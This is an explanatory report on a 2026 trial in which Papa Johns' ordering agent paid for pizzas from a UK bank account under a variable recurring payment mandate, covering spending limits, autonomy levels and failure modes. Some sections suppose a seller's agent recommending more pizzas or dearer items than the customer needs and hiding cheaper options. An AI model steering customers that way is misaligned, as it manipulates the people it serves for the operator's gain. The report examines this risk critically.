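# How an AI agent paid for Papa Johns pizzas from a UK bank account

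## The nine-pizza trial and the terms needed to follow it

In November 2026 an AI agent belonging to the pizza chain Papa Johns took a UK customer's order for nine mini margherita pizzas and requested payment directly from the customer's bank account rather than by card. An AI agent is software that uses a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, to take actions such as placing an order as well as to answer questions. An agentic payment is one that an AI agent requests or starts for a customer. TrueLayer, a London payments company, ran the trial with UK banks including Lloyds and NatWest in a test programme of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates UK financial firms. TrueLayer presented the work to the FCA and the industry on 26 November and announced it on 27 November, Black Friday.

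Most public information about the trial comes from TrueLayer, which sells the payment method used in it. The company named the parties and described the steps in its announcement, but did not say what the customer ordered. The figure of nine pizzas comes from press coverage. Dina (2026), in *Papa John’s AI agent pays from a bank account*, attributes it to the Guardian, and Pizza Marketplace's *Papa Johns U.K. completes AI ordering, direct pay pilot* (2026) draws on an article in the trade magazine Hospitality Technology.

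The trial was a demonstration, and Papa Johns has not opened the service to the public. Its UK customers can already make the same kind of bank payment without the agent. TrueLayer and Papa Johns launched that option on 3 April 2025 (Financial IT, *Pizza by Bank*, 2025). TrueLayer's *Pizza by Bank* reports that it was available across the UK and had already handled thousands of orders. The November 2026 trial was new because software requested the payment instead of a person at a checkout.

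### Who did what

Before ordering, the customer had to link a bank account to a Papa Johns account and set a spending limit with the bank. Papa Johns' agent helped with the order and then requested the payment.

TrueLayer connected the shop to the bank. It is a payment initiation provider, an authorised firm that sends a payment instruction to the customer's bank without needing to hold the customer's money. Open Banking Expo's *Global Open Banking Hub*, an industry directory, lists TrueLayer as regulated by the FCA for this work under the Payment Services Regulations 2017.

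The customer's bank held the money and made the final decision on whether to send it. TrueLayer says the bank checks every payment against the customer's limits and declines any that exceed them. The customer gives authorisation in the bank's own app, so the agent never receives a password or login. The FCA ran the programme that hosted the test but had no part in the payment.

The agent was a merchant's agent, which means it worked for the shop. A personal agent acts for the buyer and may deal with many shops. TrueLayer's publicity can obscure this difference, because its chief executive, Francesco Simoneschi, introduced the trial with the words "Personal agents are changing the way we shop", although no personal agent took part. Neely (2026), in *The first agent payment was a pizza*, treats the difference as the key detail. Papa Johns' agent worked for the seller and shaped the options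 that the customer saw, so Neely classes it as a sales channel and warns against mistaking it for the buyer's assistant.

Personal agents still make few purchases. Neely cites figures Uber gave its investors for Halloween week 2026, when third-party agents accounted for four rides and about 500 food orders out of roughly 320 million in total. A chain that puts an agent into its own ordering channel does not have to wait for personal agents to place more orders, which may be one reason the first trial of this kind was set up that way.

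### Open banking, variable recurring payments and mandates

Open banking is the UK system that lets authorised firms read a customer's account data or start payments, with the customer's consent. The firms connect to banks through application programming interfaces (APIs), which let one firm's software communicate with another's. Pay by Bank is the trade name for using this system to pay a shop directly from a bank account. Normally, the customer chooses a bank at the checkout and approves that one payment in the banking app, often with a fingerprint or face scan. The money then goes to the shop without passing through the card networks.

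Approving each payment in a banking app works well for a person with a phone in hand, but it would take away much of the convenience of having an agent place the order. The trial therefore used a variable recurring payment (VRP), an open banking arrangement that allows repeated payments of differing amounts under one approval. This approval is called a mandate. It is the customer's standing permission, which states who may receive the money and how much, and the bank enforces those limits. The customer can cancel the mandate at any time, either with the shop or in the banking app.

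Like a VRP, a card kept on file spares the customer from entering details again, but the shop or its payment processor stores the card details, or a substitute for them, and the charge runs over a card network. A Direct Debit, the usual British way of paying household bills, is more similar to a VRP because it also takes varying amounts from a bank account under a standing permission. The company collecting a Direct Debit decides the amount and gives the customer notice of it, whereas a VRP mandate contains a ceiling that the customer has agreed and the bank applies.

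VRPs predate the trial. *TrueLayer Limited*, an entry in the provider list of the UK body Open Banking, describes TrueLayer as one of the first firms to go live with them. The company sells its version as Bank on File. Its narrower claim about November 2026 is that no agentic payment had previously used the VRP APIs of Lloyds and NatWest.

A mandate of this type links one customer to one shop. Hilali (2026), writing from inside TrueLayer in *The three levels of agentic autonomy*, explains that if a customer tells a personal agent to find the best price anywhere, the permission would have to sit with the agent or cover many merchants, and the current framework supports neither. Papa Johns' agent avoided this problem because it sold only Papa Johns pizza. The trial therefore tested a case that existing mandates already cover, and a success in it would not show that they work for an agent that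 shops around.

Hilali also offers a scale for how much the human leaves to the software:

- In an agent-assisted purchase, the agent helps to search and compare, and the person pays.
- In an agent-directed purchase, the agent fills the basket and proposes it, and the person approves with one tap under an existing mandate.
- In an agent-autonomous purchase, the person sets rules and budgets beforehand and is absent when the agent pays.

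In August 2026 Hilali rated agent-assisted buying as already possible, agent-directed buying as coming soon, and agent-autonomous buying as not yet possible because it lacked suitable VRP mandates and regulatory clarity. The pizza order is closest to the agent-directed level, because a human customer was in conversation with the agent and a mandate was already in place. TrueLayer did not assign the order a level in the announcement or say whether the customer had to confirm the basket before payment.

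### The Supercharged Sandbox

The host programme, the Supercharged Sandbox, lets selected firms test AI products in a controlled setting. According to the FCA's *Supercharged Sandbox* guide, participants get a secure cloud environment with powerful processors, software tools for building and evaluating models, and mentors from finance, AI and regulation. They also get synthetic datasets, which are artificial records that imitate real financial data. The FCA describes the programme as help for firms in the "discovery and experiment phase" with AI.

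TrueLayer joined the second round, for which the FCA chose 21 organisations from 199 applications. The FCA had chosen 22 from 132 for the first. The second round opened on 13 July 2026 and runs until 31 December, so TrueLayer announced its result with about a month of access left. The 26 November presentation was part of a two-day showcase where participants could show their work to regulators, the industry and technology firms.

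Russell (2026), TrueLayer's director of communications, writes in *TrueLayer selected for FCA's Supercharged Sandbox to test agentic payments* that the round has a "particular focus" on agentic payments. But the FCA lists safer agent-led payments and commerce as the first of five areas of focus. The other four are detecting fraud and economic crime, governing AI, giving vulnerable and underserved people access to financial services, and automating compliance and business tasks.

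TrueLayer already had a working prototype by July, in which a person completed a purchase inside an AI shopping agent and paid by bank. It covered both a single immediate payment and a recurring mandate for later purchases. The sandbox was meant to test how agents could start and complete such payments securely on a consumer's behalf. The November trial added a named retailer and the banks' VRP connections.

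The FCA states that participation in the sandbox "does not indicate FCA approval, endorsement, or authorisation of a product or service". Assessors consider whether an idea is relevant, innovative, feasible and potentially useful, and whether the applicant needs the sandbox to develop it. A firm can meet all of these criteria before it has shown that its product is safe for customers. TrueLayer does hold FCA authorisation as a payments firm, but that authorisation covers its general business and long predates the pizza order.

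The FCA's list of accepted firms includes TrueLayer but not Papa Johns, Lloyds or NatWest, which suggests that the retailer and the banks took part as TrueLayer's partners. This is not certain, because the list has only 19 names for 21 places.

The FCA and TrueLayer describe the trial's setting differently, and neither has published an explanation of how the two accounts fit together. The FCA describes a sandbox, a cloud environment containing artificial data, and says live-market testing may follow it. TrueLayer describes a completed payment to a real retailer through the banks' interfaces. Both accounts could be true if, for instance, TrueLayer developed the system in the sandbox and made the payment over its normal connections.

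### What nobody has disclosed

It is not certain which bank the payment for the nine pizzas came from. TrueLayer names Lloyds and NatWest, but its word "including" means there may have been others. Neely mentions only Lloyds. Faisal (2026), in *An AI Agent Just Bought Nine Pizzas With No Card*, a report on the technology site Paktechstan, says the money left a Lloyds account. These versions are compatible. A single payment leaves one account, so if the pilot did use both banks' VRP connections for agentic payments, it probably involved more than one payment, and the pizza order may be the only one that newspapers reported. TrueLayer has not said how many payments there were.

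Faisal gives other details that TrueLayer left out of its announcement. According to Faisal, a group told the agent about its occasion and dietary needs, the agent suggested flavours and quantities, and the group confirmed the order before the agent requested payment. Faisal also says the mandate had one limit for each transaction and another for each month. These details are plausible, but neither TrueLayer, Papa Johns nor the banks have confirmed them. Faisal says the customer approves each payment in the banking app, but TrueLayer says the customer sets up the mandate once and the bank then checks payments against it. TrueLayer's description matches how VRPs work and is the safer one to follow.

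The main gaps, as of early December 2026, are these:

| Question | What is public |
|---|---|
| Price of the order | No figure |
| Number of payments | No count, though TrueLayer mentions the connections of two banks |
| Size of the spending limits | No amounts |
| Identity of the customer | No name, and no word on whether this was a member of the public or someone connected with the trial |
| Model behind the agent | No name |
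| Failure rate | No figure for failed orders, wrong orders or declined payments |
| Findings | A presentation at the FCA's showcase, but no published report |

Neither Anthropic's involvement in the sandbox nor Papa Johns' own ordering assistant shows which model took the pizza order. Anthropic, an AI company, gives sandbox participants access to its Claude models, but the FCA presents this as help with experiments and development. Papa Johns' assistant, Lou AI, runs on Google Cloud's Food Ordering agent, according to Retail Technology Innovation Hub's *Papa Johns lays claim to industry first with launch of Lou AI*, but nothing published connects Lou AI with the UK trial.

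The missing failure rate matters more than the missing model. A completed order shows that the chain from conversation to bank payment can work, but not how many attempts came before it, how often the agent misheard a request, or whether anyone tried a payment over the limit to check that the bank would refuse it. Pizza Marketplace reported the pilot as a success without saying who had judged it or by what measure. Without both the order's price and the size of the limits, an outsider also cannot tell whether the order came close to the ceiling that is supposed to protect the customer.

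Neely compares the order to the first commercial purchase with bitcoin, which was for two Papa Johns pizzas in 2010. That purchase showed that bitcoin could pay for things, though most bitcoin turnover today is trading.

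## Linking the bank account and setting the spending limits

Neither Papa Johns nor TrueLayer has published the screens that the trial's customer saw. But TrueLayer's instructions for developers and the technical standard from the UK body Open Banking both describe the usual VRP set-up. The trial used the banks' VRP connections, so its set-up was probably similar.

### From the shop to the banking app and back

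Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* covers the exchange between the provider and the bank, and TrueLayer's *Create a payment mandate* covers the shop's part. For a Papa Johns customer, the two combine into this sequence:

1. The customer opens their Papa Johns account, chooses to link a bank account and agrees to the spending limits.
2. Papa Johns' system asks TrueLayer for a mandate. It sends the limits, the account that will receive the money, and the customer's name with an email address or phone number. TrueLayer replies with an identifier for the mandate and a temporary token, which lasts 15 minutes and serves only to take the customer through the approval.
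3. The customer picks a bank and consents to the mandate.
4. TrueLayer registers a consent request with the bank. The bank creates a record, marks it as awaiting authorisation and returns a consent identifier.
5. The customer's phone switches to the banking app. The customer proves their identity, reviews the limits, chooses an account if they have not already done so, and approves or rejects the request.
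6. The bank marks the consent as authorised and sends the customer back with a code. TrueLayer exchanges this code with the bank for an access token, a string of characters that its software will present with later payment requests.

TrueLayer then automatically notifies the shop that the customer has authorised the mandate. If the set-up fails, TrueLayer instead notifies the shop of the failure and the stage at which it happened, according to TrueLayer's *Mandate webhooks*.

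The mandate takes effect when the customer approves it in the banking app. Until then, the bank has only TrueLayer's claim that the customer agreed. The bank tests that claim through strong customer authentication, a legally required identity check that uses two independent factors, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint. Open Banking's *VRP Payments with SCA exemption* (2026) also requires the bank to display every limit. Banks that use face recognition should delay the scan or wait for a tap, since a phone could otherwise approve a mandate before its owner had read it.

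Under the Open Banking standard, the customer chooses the spending limit on a screen that belongs to the shop or the provider, before going to the banking app. The bank enforces the limit, though TrueLayer says that the customer also sets it "with their bank". In the banking app, the customer can only accept or reject the request as a whole. Someone who expected £60 a month and sees £300 has to reject it and go back to the shop. Open Banking requires the provider either to let customers enter their own figures or to fill in figures that they can change, so a shop is not allowed to offer only a fixed limit.

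The bank normally adds the shop to the customer's list of trusted payees, so later payments within the mandate do not need fresh authentication. The bank must tell the customer when it adds the shop, and it may still ask for authentication in exceptional circumstances, such as suspected fraud.

### Why the agent needs no password

Once the set-up is complete, each party has a different piece of the arrangement:

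| Party | What it holds |
|---|---|
| Customer | The bank login, and an email or text message that confirms the limits and explains how to cancel |
| Bank | The money, and the record of the consent and its limits |
| TrueLayer | The consent identifier and the bank's access token |
| Papa Johns | The mandate identifier, and its own credentials for sending requests to TrueLayer |
| Papa Johns' agent | No bank password or login; Papa Johns has not said how it connects the agent to its payment system |

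The agent doesn't need the customer's bank password. The customer already proved their identity to the bank during the set-up, and the access token now links each of TrueLayer's requests to the permission the customer gave. The agent only needs a way to ask Papa Johns' system to request a payment of a certain amount.

Someone who knew only the mandate identifier could not take money. According to TrueLayer's *Create a payment on a mandate*, the shop must also send an access token from TrueLayer and sign the request with a private key. Papa Johns and TrueLayer therefore have their own credentials to protect.

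### What a mandate contains

Open Banking's *Domestic VRP consents* lists the fields of a mandate and marks which ones a provider must fill in. These are the ones that matter most to a customer or a shop:

| Field | Status | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum per payment | Compulsory | An amount and a currency |
| Maximum per period | At least one compulsory | Covers a day, week, fortnight, month, half-year or year |
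| How each period runs | Compulsory | By the calendar, or from the date of consent |
| Type of VRP | Compulsory | Shows whether the money moves between the customer's own accounts or pays for something |
| Authentication for later payments | Compulsory | Can state that none is necessary |
| Payee's account | Optional | See the exception for shops below |
| Customer's account | Optional | The customer can choose it in the banking app |
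| Start date | Optional | If blank, the mandate starts on approval |
| End date | Optional | If blank, the mandate has no end |

The payee's account is optional because the standard serves two arrangements. When later payments need no fresh authentication, as TrueLayer describes for Papa Johns, the mandate must specify the payee. Open Banking's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs* describes another arrangement, in which the provider authenticates the customer itself and names the payee in each payment request. A personal agent would need a mandate that names no shop to be able to shop around. The data format already allows this, but the bank must have a contract with the provider before it accepts the arrangement.

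A contract of this kind can also let the provider leave out the normally compulsory spending limits at set-up and supply them with each payment instead. TrueLayer's *Create a mandate*, however, requires limits in every request. It also lists four approved uses for a new class of mandates that pay organisations. Shops are not among them, but this is a matter of commercial terms rather than of what a mandate can contain.

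The standard's limits don't cover the number of payments or what is bought, so a customer cannot use them to allow only two orders a month, or pizzas but not desserts. Banks may add their own restrictions to mandates that pay businesses.

### How the limits work: an invented example

Suppose a customer gave a pizza shop a mandate in an earlier month for payments of up to £30 each and £60 in total per calendar month. These figures are invented.

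| Payment request | Bank's response | Left for March |
|---|---|---|
| £24 on 3 March | Pays | £36 |
| £27 on 12 March | Pays | £9 |
| £12 on 20 March | Declines, because the month's total would reach £63 | £9 |
| £31 on any day | Declines, because it exceeds £30 | No change |

The declined payments don't count towards the allowance, so an order of £9 or less could still go through in March. Open Banking states that neither the bank nor the provider should recalculate the remaining amount after a refund. If the shop got the £27 order wrong and refunded it, the customer would still have only £9 left for the month, and the bank would decline a repeat of the order.

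The monthly limit applies to a calendar month, not to any 30-day period. If the customer had bought nothing in March, the bank could pay for two £30 orders on 31 March and two more on 1 April, a total of £120 in two days under a £60 monthly limit. Yapily, another open banking provider, resets the limit at midnight UTC on the first of the month, according to its *mandate details*. That is 1 a.m. in the UK during British Summer Time, so under Yapily's rule an order at half past midnight on 1 April would still count towards March.

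The standard has a rule for part periods, but it only sometimes reduces that total. When a calendar limit starts partway through a period, the bank scales down the first period's allowance:

first month's limit = monthly limit × days remaining, including the first day ÷ days in the month

Open Banking's example is a limit of £31 a month that starts on 15 October. Seventeen of October's 31 days remain, so the customer can spend £17 before November. If the invented pizza mandate started on 16 November, its limit for that month would be £30. The bank could then pay at most £90 across 30 November and 1 December. At every later month-end it could pay the full £120, because the scaling applies only to the first period.

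The same rule can block a new customer's first order. Someone who agreed to the £60 limit on 27 November could spend only £8 before December, so the bank would decline a first order of £24 even though it was well below both figures on the screen. A shop can avoid this by counting the month from the date of consent. The customer would then have the full £60 from 27 November to 26 December, and the doubling could happen on 26 and 27 December instead of at the month-end.

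Some banks may restrict the choice of spending limits. Open Banking requires banks to support all the period lengths and both ways of counting them, but TrueLayer warns developers that Monzo, a UK app-based bank, does not support calendar periods or daily, weekly, fortnightly or half-yearly limits.

If the bank supports it, a second limit can close most of the gap. A mandate can have up to six limits, one for each length of period, and they all apply at once. Adding a limit of £30 a day to the invented mandate would cut the two-day maximum from £120 to £60. A limit of £60 a calendar week would usually help too, because most months end in the middle of a week. It would not help on Sunday 31 January and Monday 1 February 2027, because the weekly and monthly limits both reset on the Monday.

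### Choosing the limits

A low limit causes declined orders. With a limit of £30 per payment, the bank declines a £28 order once the shop adds a £3 delivery charge, even if the customer has spent nothing that month. A high limit avoids this, but the customer could lose more if the agent orders the wrong thing or orders twice, since the bank does not judge whether a payment within the limits is sensible.

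One reason to start with low limits is that the customer may not notice a limit is too high until money has gone, but will notice one that is too low when an order is first declined. The customer could set the payment limit a little above their largest routine order, including delivery, and base the monthly limit on how often they usually order. For an occasional party, they could approve a single bank payment or use a card instead of keeping a high limit all year.

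The shop fills in the figures on the customer's behalf, and it has a reason to prefer higher ones because it may lose a sale each time a payment is declined. Open Banking expects the provider to keep the limits "sufficiently narrow" and suited to both the service and the customer's circumstances. Yapily reports that, under the industry agreement on VRPs to businesses, limits should similarly reflect what a payer would reasonably expect to pay. Neither rule gives a figure for pizza, and a shop and its customer could disagree about what is reasonable.

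An end date is also worth setting. Open Banking has no rule that closes an unused mandate, and a bank should not withdraw a provider's access just because the provider has requested no payments. A student who links an account for one academic year and leaves the end date blank could still have a working mandate years later. With an end date, the mandate would lapse without any action from the student.

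A payment within the limits that the customer approved can still fail. The bank can apply its own ceiling for the customer's ordinary online payments, and it does so when the payment request arrives, not when the customer approves the mandate.

### Changing or cancelling a mandate

A customer cannot raise or lower the limits of an existing mandate. Open Banking lets providers update the bank's record only to move it to a newer version of the standard, and the bank must reject any update that changes the amounts or dates. To change a limit, the shop has to create a new mandate and the customer has to approve it in the banking app, even if the shop's app has a button for changing the limits.

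TrueLayer treats cancelling the old mandate as optional when a shop creates a replacement. Customers could end up with a higher total limit than they intended, because banks apply each mandate's limit separately, even when several pay the same shop. Someone who replaced a £60 monthly limit with a £40 one but left the old mandate active would raise the total to £100 a month. Checking that the old mandate has been cancelled would prevent this.

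TrueLayer's *Consent guidelines for VRP mandates* requires shops to let customers view and cancel their mandates in the shop's app or website. Open Banking advises placing the list of mandates no more than two clicks from the home screen and showing at most two screens before the cancellation. When a customer cancels, the shop informs TrueLayer, which must tell the bank to delete the consent as soon as practically possible.

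The customer can also cancel the mandate in the banking app, usually under a heading such as "open banking connections". Open Banking's *PIS VRP Access Dashboard* (2024) tells banks to show the provider's name followed by the shop's, so the entry would probably read "TrueLayer via Papa Johns". The bank then blocks TrueLayer's access and refuses any further requests under the mandate. In an emergency this is safer, because it does not depend on the shop or TrueLayer to pass on the cancellation. The bank must also advise the customer to tell the provider, since the customer may still have an account or an unpaid order with the shop.

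Removing the shop from the bank's list of trusted payees does not cancel the mandate, but the customer has to authenticate again before the bank will make more payments under it.

Customers who cancel a mandate and then change their minds should expect to repeat the set-up. The standard lets them approve the same mandate again, with its limits unchanged, only if they cancelled at the bank rather than through the provider. TrueLayer is stricter. Its *Revoke a payment mandate* tells shops that they cannot reinstate a cancelled mandate and must create a new one.

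Cancelling the mandate stops future payments, but it may not stop one already under way. Under the standard, the customer cannot withdraw a payment instruction once TrueLayer has sent it to the bank. The bank may still complete that payment, and Open Banking warns that banks differ in how they handle this. Cancelling the mandate also doesn't cancel the food or request a refund, so a customer who regrets an order just after placing it would need to contact the shop for both.

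## From the conversation to the payment

Once the mandate was in place, the customer could start ordering. Published accounts of the trial describe the conversation and the completed payment but give few details of the steps between them. The table fills in those steps based on how VRPs normally work, and its last column shows which steps were reported and which are inferred. Nobody has published the trial's records, so the third column lists the records such a system would usually keep.

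| Step | Who or what decides | Record | Basis for the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Customer describes the occasion and dietary needs | Customer | Chat log | Trial report |
| 2. Agent suggests flavours and quantities | Agent | Chat log | Trial report |
| 3. Customer confirms the order | Customer | Chat log | Trial report |
| 4. Shop prices the basket | Papa Johns' ordering system | Order with items and total | Inference |
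| 5. Agent requests payment | Agent, through Papa Johns' system | Signed payment request | Trial report for the request, inference for the route |
| 6. TrueLayer sends the instruction to the bank | TrueLayer | Payment identifier and status | Inference |
| 7. Bank checks the payment against the mandate | Bank | Acceptance or refusal | Trial report |
| 8. Money leaves the account | Bank | Entry on the bank statement | Trial report |
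| 9. Shop releases the order | Papa Johns | Order status | Inference |

Faisal, the only source for the first three steps, does not say whether the group accepted the agent's first suggestion or replaced it with something plainer.

The price probably came from Papa Johns' ordering system, because a language model can produce a plausible but wrong total. The total then goes into the payment request in pence, so £27.50 becomes 2750. Adding or dropping a zero is an easy mistake to make in this conversion. TrueLayer's *Bank on file integration checklist* describes an example mandate with a limit of £1,000 a month, but the sample code beside it sets the limit at 1,000,000 pence, which is £10,000.

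To take a payment on a mandate, the shop must send TrueLayer the mandate identifier, the amount, the currency and a reference. None of these fields lists the food. The bank and TrueLayer can therefore show how much Papa Johns received and when, but only Papa Johns can show what the customer asked for. If the agent had ignored a dietary requirement, the evidence would be in the chat log.

The shop also attaches a unique code called an idempotency key. If the connection drops, the shop can resend the request with the same key without creating a second payment. But if the agent mistook a delay for a failure and placed the order again, the new request would have a different key and the customer could pay twice.

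Open Banking UK's *Domestic VRPS* standard requires the bank to execute the payment immediately, with some exceptions. The shop may have to wait longer for money it can use. GoCardless' *Variable Recurring Payments*, a guide from another payment provider, says that confirmation takes seconds but the funds arrive on the same day or the next business day. *Statuses*, from the payments company Acquired, labels a payment "executed" at the first stage and "settled" at the second.

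A pizza kitchen cannot wait until the next business day for a payment to complete. TrueLayer can notify shops when treating a payment as complete is an acceptable risk, and Papa Johns could start cooking then. If the payment failed, the agent would need to tell the customer and offer another way to pay.

### Did the customer approve each payment?

Everyone agrees that the customer approved something in the banking app. TrueLayer describes a single approval, given when the customer set up the mandate, while Faisal reports an approval for every payment.

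TrueLayer's announcement may have caused the confusion. It says "Authorisation happens within the user's bank app" but doesn't specify whether the customer authorises the mandate or the payment. Dina writes that the customer "approves inside their bank app", which is also ambiguous. Pizza Marketplace refers to "payment authorization", which sounds more like a check on every purchase.

The technical documents support the idea that the customer gives approval only once. TrueLayer tells developers that a payment on an authorised mandate needs no further authorisation and executes immediately, and GoCardless says the customer does not have to act for each payment. Faisal's article also says the trial used VRP technology to authorise payments of different amounts in advance, which is hard to reconcile with the customer approving each one.

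Faisal could still be right about this order. TrueLayer's July prototype could also take a single payment, which customers normally approve in the banking app, as they do at Papa Johns' existing Pay by Bank checkout. Or a bank might have asked for an extra check during a test. But a trial that relied on approval for every payment would have had little need for the banks' VRP connections, which TrueLayer and Faisal both say it used. Most likely, the customer approved the mandate in the banking app and later confirmed the order in the chat.

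The difference determines where a person can last stop a mistake. With approval for each payment, the customer sees the payee and the amount on a screen that the bank controls. If the agent had ordered ninety pizzas instead of nine, the customer could have noticed the price there and refused. Under a mandate, the customer last checks the order in the chat, which Papa Johns controls, and relies on the agent to accurately show the basket and the total that the shop is about to charge. The bank would stop the order for ninety pizzas only if it cost more than the mandate allowed.

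If the customer had to approve each payment, the agent also couldn't buy anything while they were away from their phone. And the trial would be much less novel, since Papa Johns would in effect have added a chatbot to the bank payment it launched in 2025.

### How much the agent decided

The agent in the trial had little freedom because the customer had chosen the shop, the bank account and the spending limits before the conversation began. The agent suggested food and, once the group had agreed, requested the payment. TrueLayer's announcement calls it a "checkout agent", which is a fair description.

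Hilali illustrates TrueLayer's three levels of autonomy with purchases for a wedding:

- **Agent-assisted:** The agent helps to compare venues, and the person decides and pays.
- **Agent-directed:** The agent finds a band, checks that it is free and within budget, and asks whether to pay a £200 deposit. One tap is enough, because the person has already authorised a mandate on that site.
- **Agent-autonomous:** The person sets a budget for flowers, decorations, signage, stationery and favours, and the agent buys them without asking again.

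The pizza order closely resembles the band booking, so it belongs at the agent-directed level if Faisal is right that the group confirmed it. Otherwise, it would not fit the scale neatly, because the customer would have been present but not made the final decision.

A standing instruction is harder to classify. Suppose an office worker asks Papa Johns' agent to arrange lunch every Friday. The level depends on the exact instruction:

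| Instruction | Level | What the agent chooses | Is a mandate for one shop enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Suggest a lunch and ask me before you buy it" | Agent-directed | The food, subject to approval | Yes |
| "Order the same pizza every week" | Agent-autonomous | Nothing | Yes |
| "Order whatever suits the team" | Agent-autonomous | The food | Yes |
| "Order from whichever restaurant is best" | Agent-autonomous | The restaurant and the food | No |

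Hilali's levels depend more on whether a person is there to approve the purchase than on how much judgement the agent uses. Repeating the same pizza order counts as autonomous because nobody is present when the agent pays, even though a simple timer could trigger the order. TrueLayer's checklist already recommends mandates for unattended payments such as subscriptions. The agent in the trial made more choices than a repeat order requires but sits lower on the scale.

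Hilali says agent-autonomous buying is not possible yet, partly because existing mandates each cover a single shop. That obstacle applies only to the last instruction in the table. The mandate's design is adequate for the other two autonomous instructions, although Hilali also wants clearer regulation, and banks would have to be ready to accept such payments.

Even a simple repeat order can go wrong when nobody is watching. Suppose the agent orders a £15 lunch every Friday and the mandate allows £60 per calendar month. January 2027 has five Fridays. The first is New Year's Day, when the office is closed, but the bank would still pay because the order is within the limits. The next three lunches would use up the remaining £45, and the bank would decline the one on 29 January, when people were expecting food.

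The agent could avoid the New Year's Day order by messaging the worker first, but someone would have to decide what it should do if the worker doesn't reply. The purchase is autonomous if the agent orders anyway. If it waits for a yes, the purchase is agent-directed, and a busy worker may go without lunch.

For one class of business mandates, TrueLayer requires the shop to state whether the customer is "present" or "not_present" for each payment. If the same rule applied to food orders, the trial's order would probably count as present, and a Friday lunch ordered unattended would count as not present. The bank couldn't tell from either label whether an AI agent chose the food.

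Takeaway food is a plausible early use for autonomous buying. Hilali cites a survey in which 31% of UK shoppers would let an AI agent shop for them. Openness to agent purchases reached 56% for meal delivery and fell sharply above £100. Hilali also reports that 76% of consumers think it important to set strict boundaries in advance, such as spending limits for particular types of product. The shop or the agent would have to enforce limits by product type, because a bank mandate cannot.

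### Whose interests the agent serves

A merchant's agent and a personal agent might answer the same question differently. If a customer asks how many pizzas twelve people need, the shop earns more if its agent recommends a higher number. A personal agent doesn't sell pizza and could also check whether another restaurant is cheaper, though its operator may have commercial interests of its own.

Papa Johns' descriptions of its Google Cloud ordering agent, which may or may not be the software in the UK trial, support Neely's view that a seller's agent is a sales channel. According to National Technology News' *Google Cloud launches voice AI ordering tool in partnership with Papa Johns*, the company says the tool reduces abandoned baskets and builds brand loyalty. The tool also offers to repeat a recent order for returning loyalty customers, and saves them from leaving the app to look for better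 promotional codes. These features can save customers time and perhaps money, but customers who stay in the app are also less likely to see a competitor's price.

A defender of the trial could reply that the customer remained in control, since the group confirmed the basket and the customer had set the spending limits. Shop websites and counter staff also try to sell things, and most customers understand that. This is a good reply for nine plain pizzas, because the group knew what it was getting and could judge the price. It is less convincing when a customer depends on the agent's advice about quantities or deals, because a customer who can reject a poor suggestion and limit spending may still never learn about a better option.

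Neely accepts that limits set with the bank might make delegated buying safe enough for routine orders, but thinks one sandbox trial cannot settle the question. Neely expects agents run by merchants and banks to reach customers before independent agents do.

Events in the United States offer some support for that forecast. Yang reports in *How Smaller Banks Are Giving Agents Access to Accounts* that large banks such as JPMorgan are restricting AI agents' access to customers' accounts. Papa Johns' agent would not need such access, because it only requests a payment.

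### What would change with a personal agent

In the trial, Papa Johns could vouch for its own agent. The shop's signature on a payment request shows TrueLayer that the request came from Papa Johns, and the mandate shows the bank that the customer agreed to pay Papa Johns. A personal agent belongs to neither the shop nor the bank, so someone would have to identify it and check what the customer has allowed it to do.

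The simplest arrangement would leave the payment as it is. The personal agent would place the order with Papa Johns, and Papa Johns would request the money under its existing mandate. Before accepting the order, the shop would need two kinds of proof:

- **Identity:** Which agent is making the request, and who operates it? Otherwise, any software could pose as the customer's assistant.
- **Authority:** Has this customer allowed the agent to buy? A genuine assistant might have permission only to compare prices.

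If the customer gave the agent their Papa Johns password, the shop could not tell the two apart, and the agent could do anything the customer could do in that account. A digitally signed permission would be safer if it named the agent, the customer, the permitted purchases and an expiry date. The shop could then check the permission before each order, and the customer could cancel it without changing a password.

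The UK has no settled rules for such proof. The FCA plans a framework covering agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). Card networks are building their own systems, and Mastercard (2026) says its own makes the agent a recognised and authenticated participant in the payment.

If each mandate covered only one shop, the customer would have to approve every new shop in the banking app before the agent could buy there. The bank also could not enforce a total budget, because it applies each mandate's limits separately. In Hilali's wedding example, the agent may spend up to £500 per merchant and £2,000 in total. If it bought the five kinds of item from five suppliers, the mandates would allow £2,500 in total, so the agent itself would have to keep its spending within £2,000.

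A single mandate covering many shops would let the bank enforce the £2,000 limit. But if the mandate named no shops, the bank could not check that the customer had approved a particular payee, and a fraudster who deceived the agent could receive money within the limit. The customer could reduce that risk by approving a list of shops in advance, but then the agent could not buy from a cheaper shop not on the list.

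## What the bank's limits stop and what they let through

The customer's bank can see the payee, amount, time and mandate for a payment request, but not the basket. It therefore cannot tell whether a £24 order contains the pizza the customer wanted.

An agent can stay within the customer's spending limit and still spend more than the customer wanted. If the customer wanted one £12 pizza and the agent bought two for £24, the bank would have no reason to object. TrueLayer states that no AI agent can exceed the limit, and Dina's conclusion that "the agent cannot overspend" is true only in that sense. The examples below use the same invented mandate as before, with limits of £30 per payment and £60 per calendar month.

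### Failures the bank can stop

The bank can stop a payment when the problem shows up in the details it checks. If a misplaced decimal point turns a £27 order into a request for £270, the bank declines it because it is above the £30 limit. If a fault or a fraudster replaces the shop's account details with someone else's, the bank declines the request because the payee no longer matches the mandate. The bank also refuses all new requests once the mandate has expired or the customer has cancelled it.

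These checks don't depend on the agent working properly. The bank would refuse the £270 request whether it came from a programming error, a misunderstanding or an attack.

Keeping the bank login away from the agent helps protect the account from thieves, but it does not prevent mistakes in the order.

### Failures inside the limits

At the end of November the FCA said that AI agents need clear limits to protect consumers, as O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*. A spending limit is only one of the limits an ordering agent needs. Most of the safeguards in this table would have to come from the shop:

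| Failure | How it would show | Who could notice first | Most useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misread order | Wrong item, size or quantity in the basket | Customer, before paying | Final basket confirmation |
| Unwanted extra | One more item and a slightly higher total | Customer, before paying | Final confirmation that marks additions |
| Duplicate order | Two similar orders close together | Shop | Duplicate check |
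| Dearer item pushed by the seller's agent | Often no visible sign | Possibly nobody | A cheaper suitable option beside the suggestion |
| Allergy request ignored | Conflict between the request and the recipe | Shop, if it checks | Automatic check against recipe data |
| Someone else using the shop account | Unfamiliar order or address | Shop, or customer through a bank alert | Fresh identity check for a new address, and instant bank notifications |

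### Misread orders and unwanted extras

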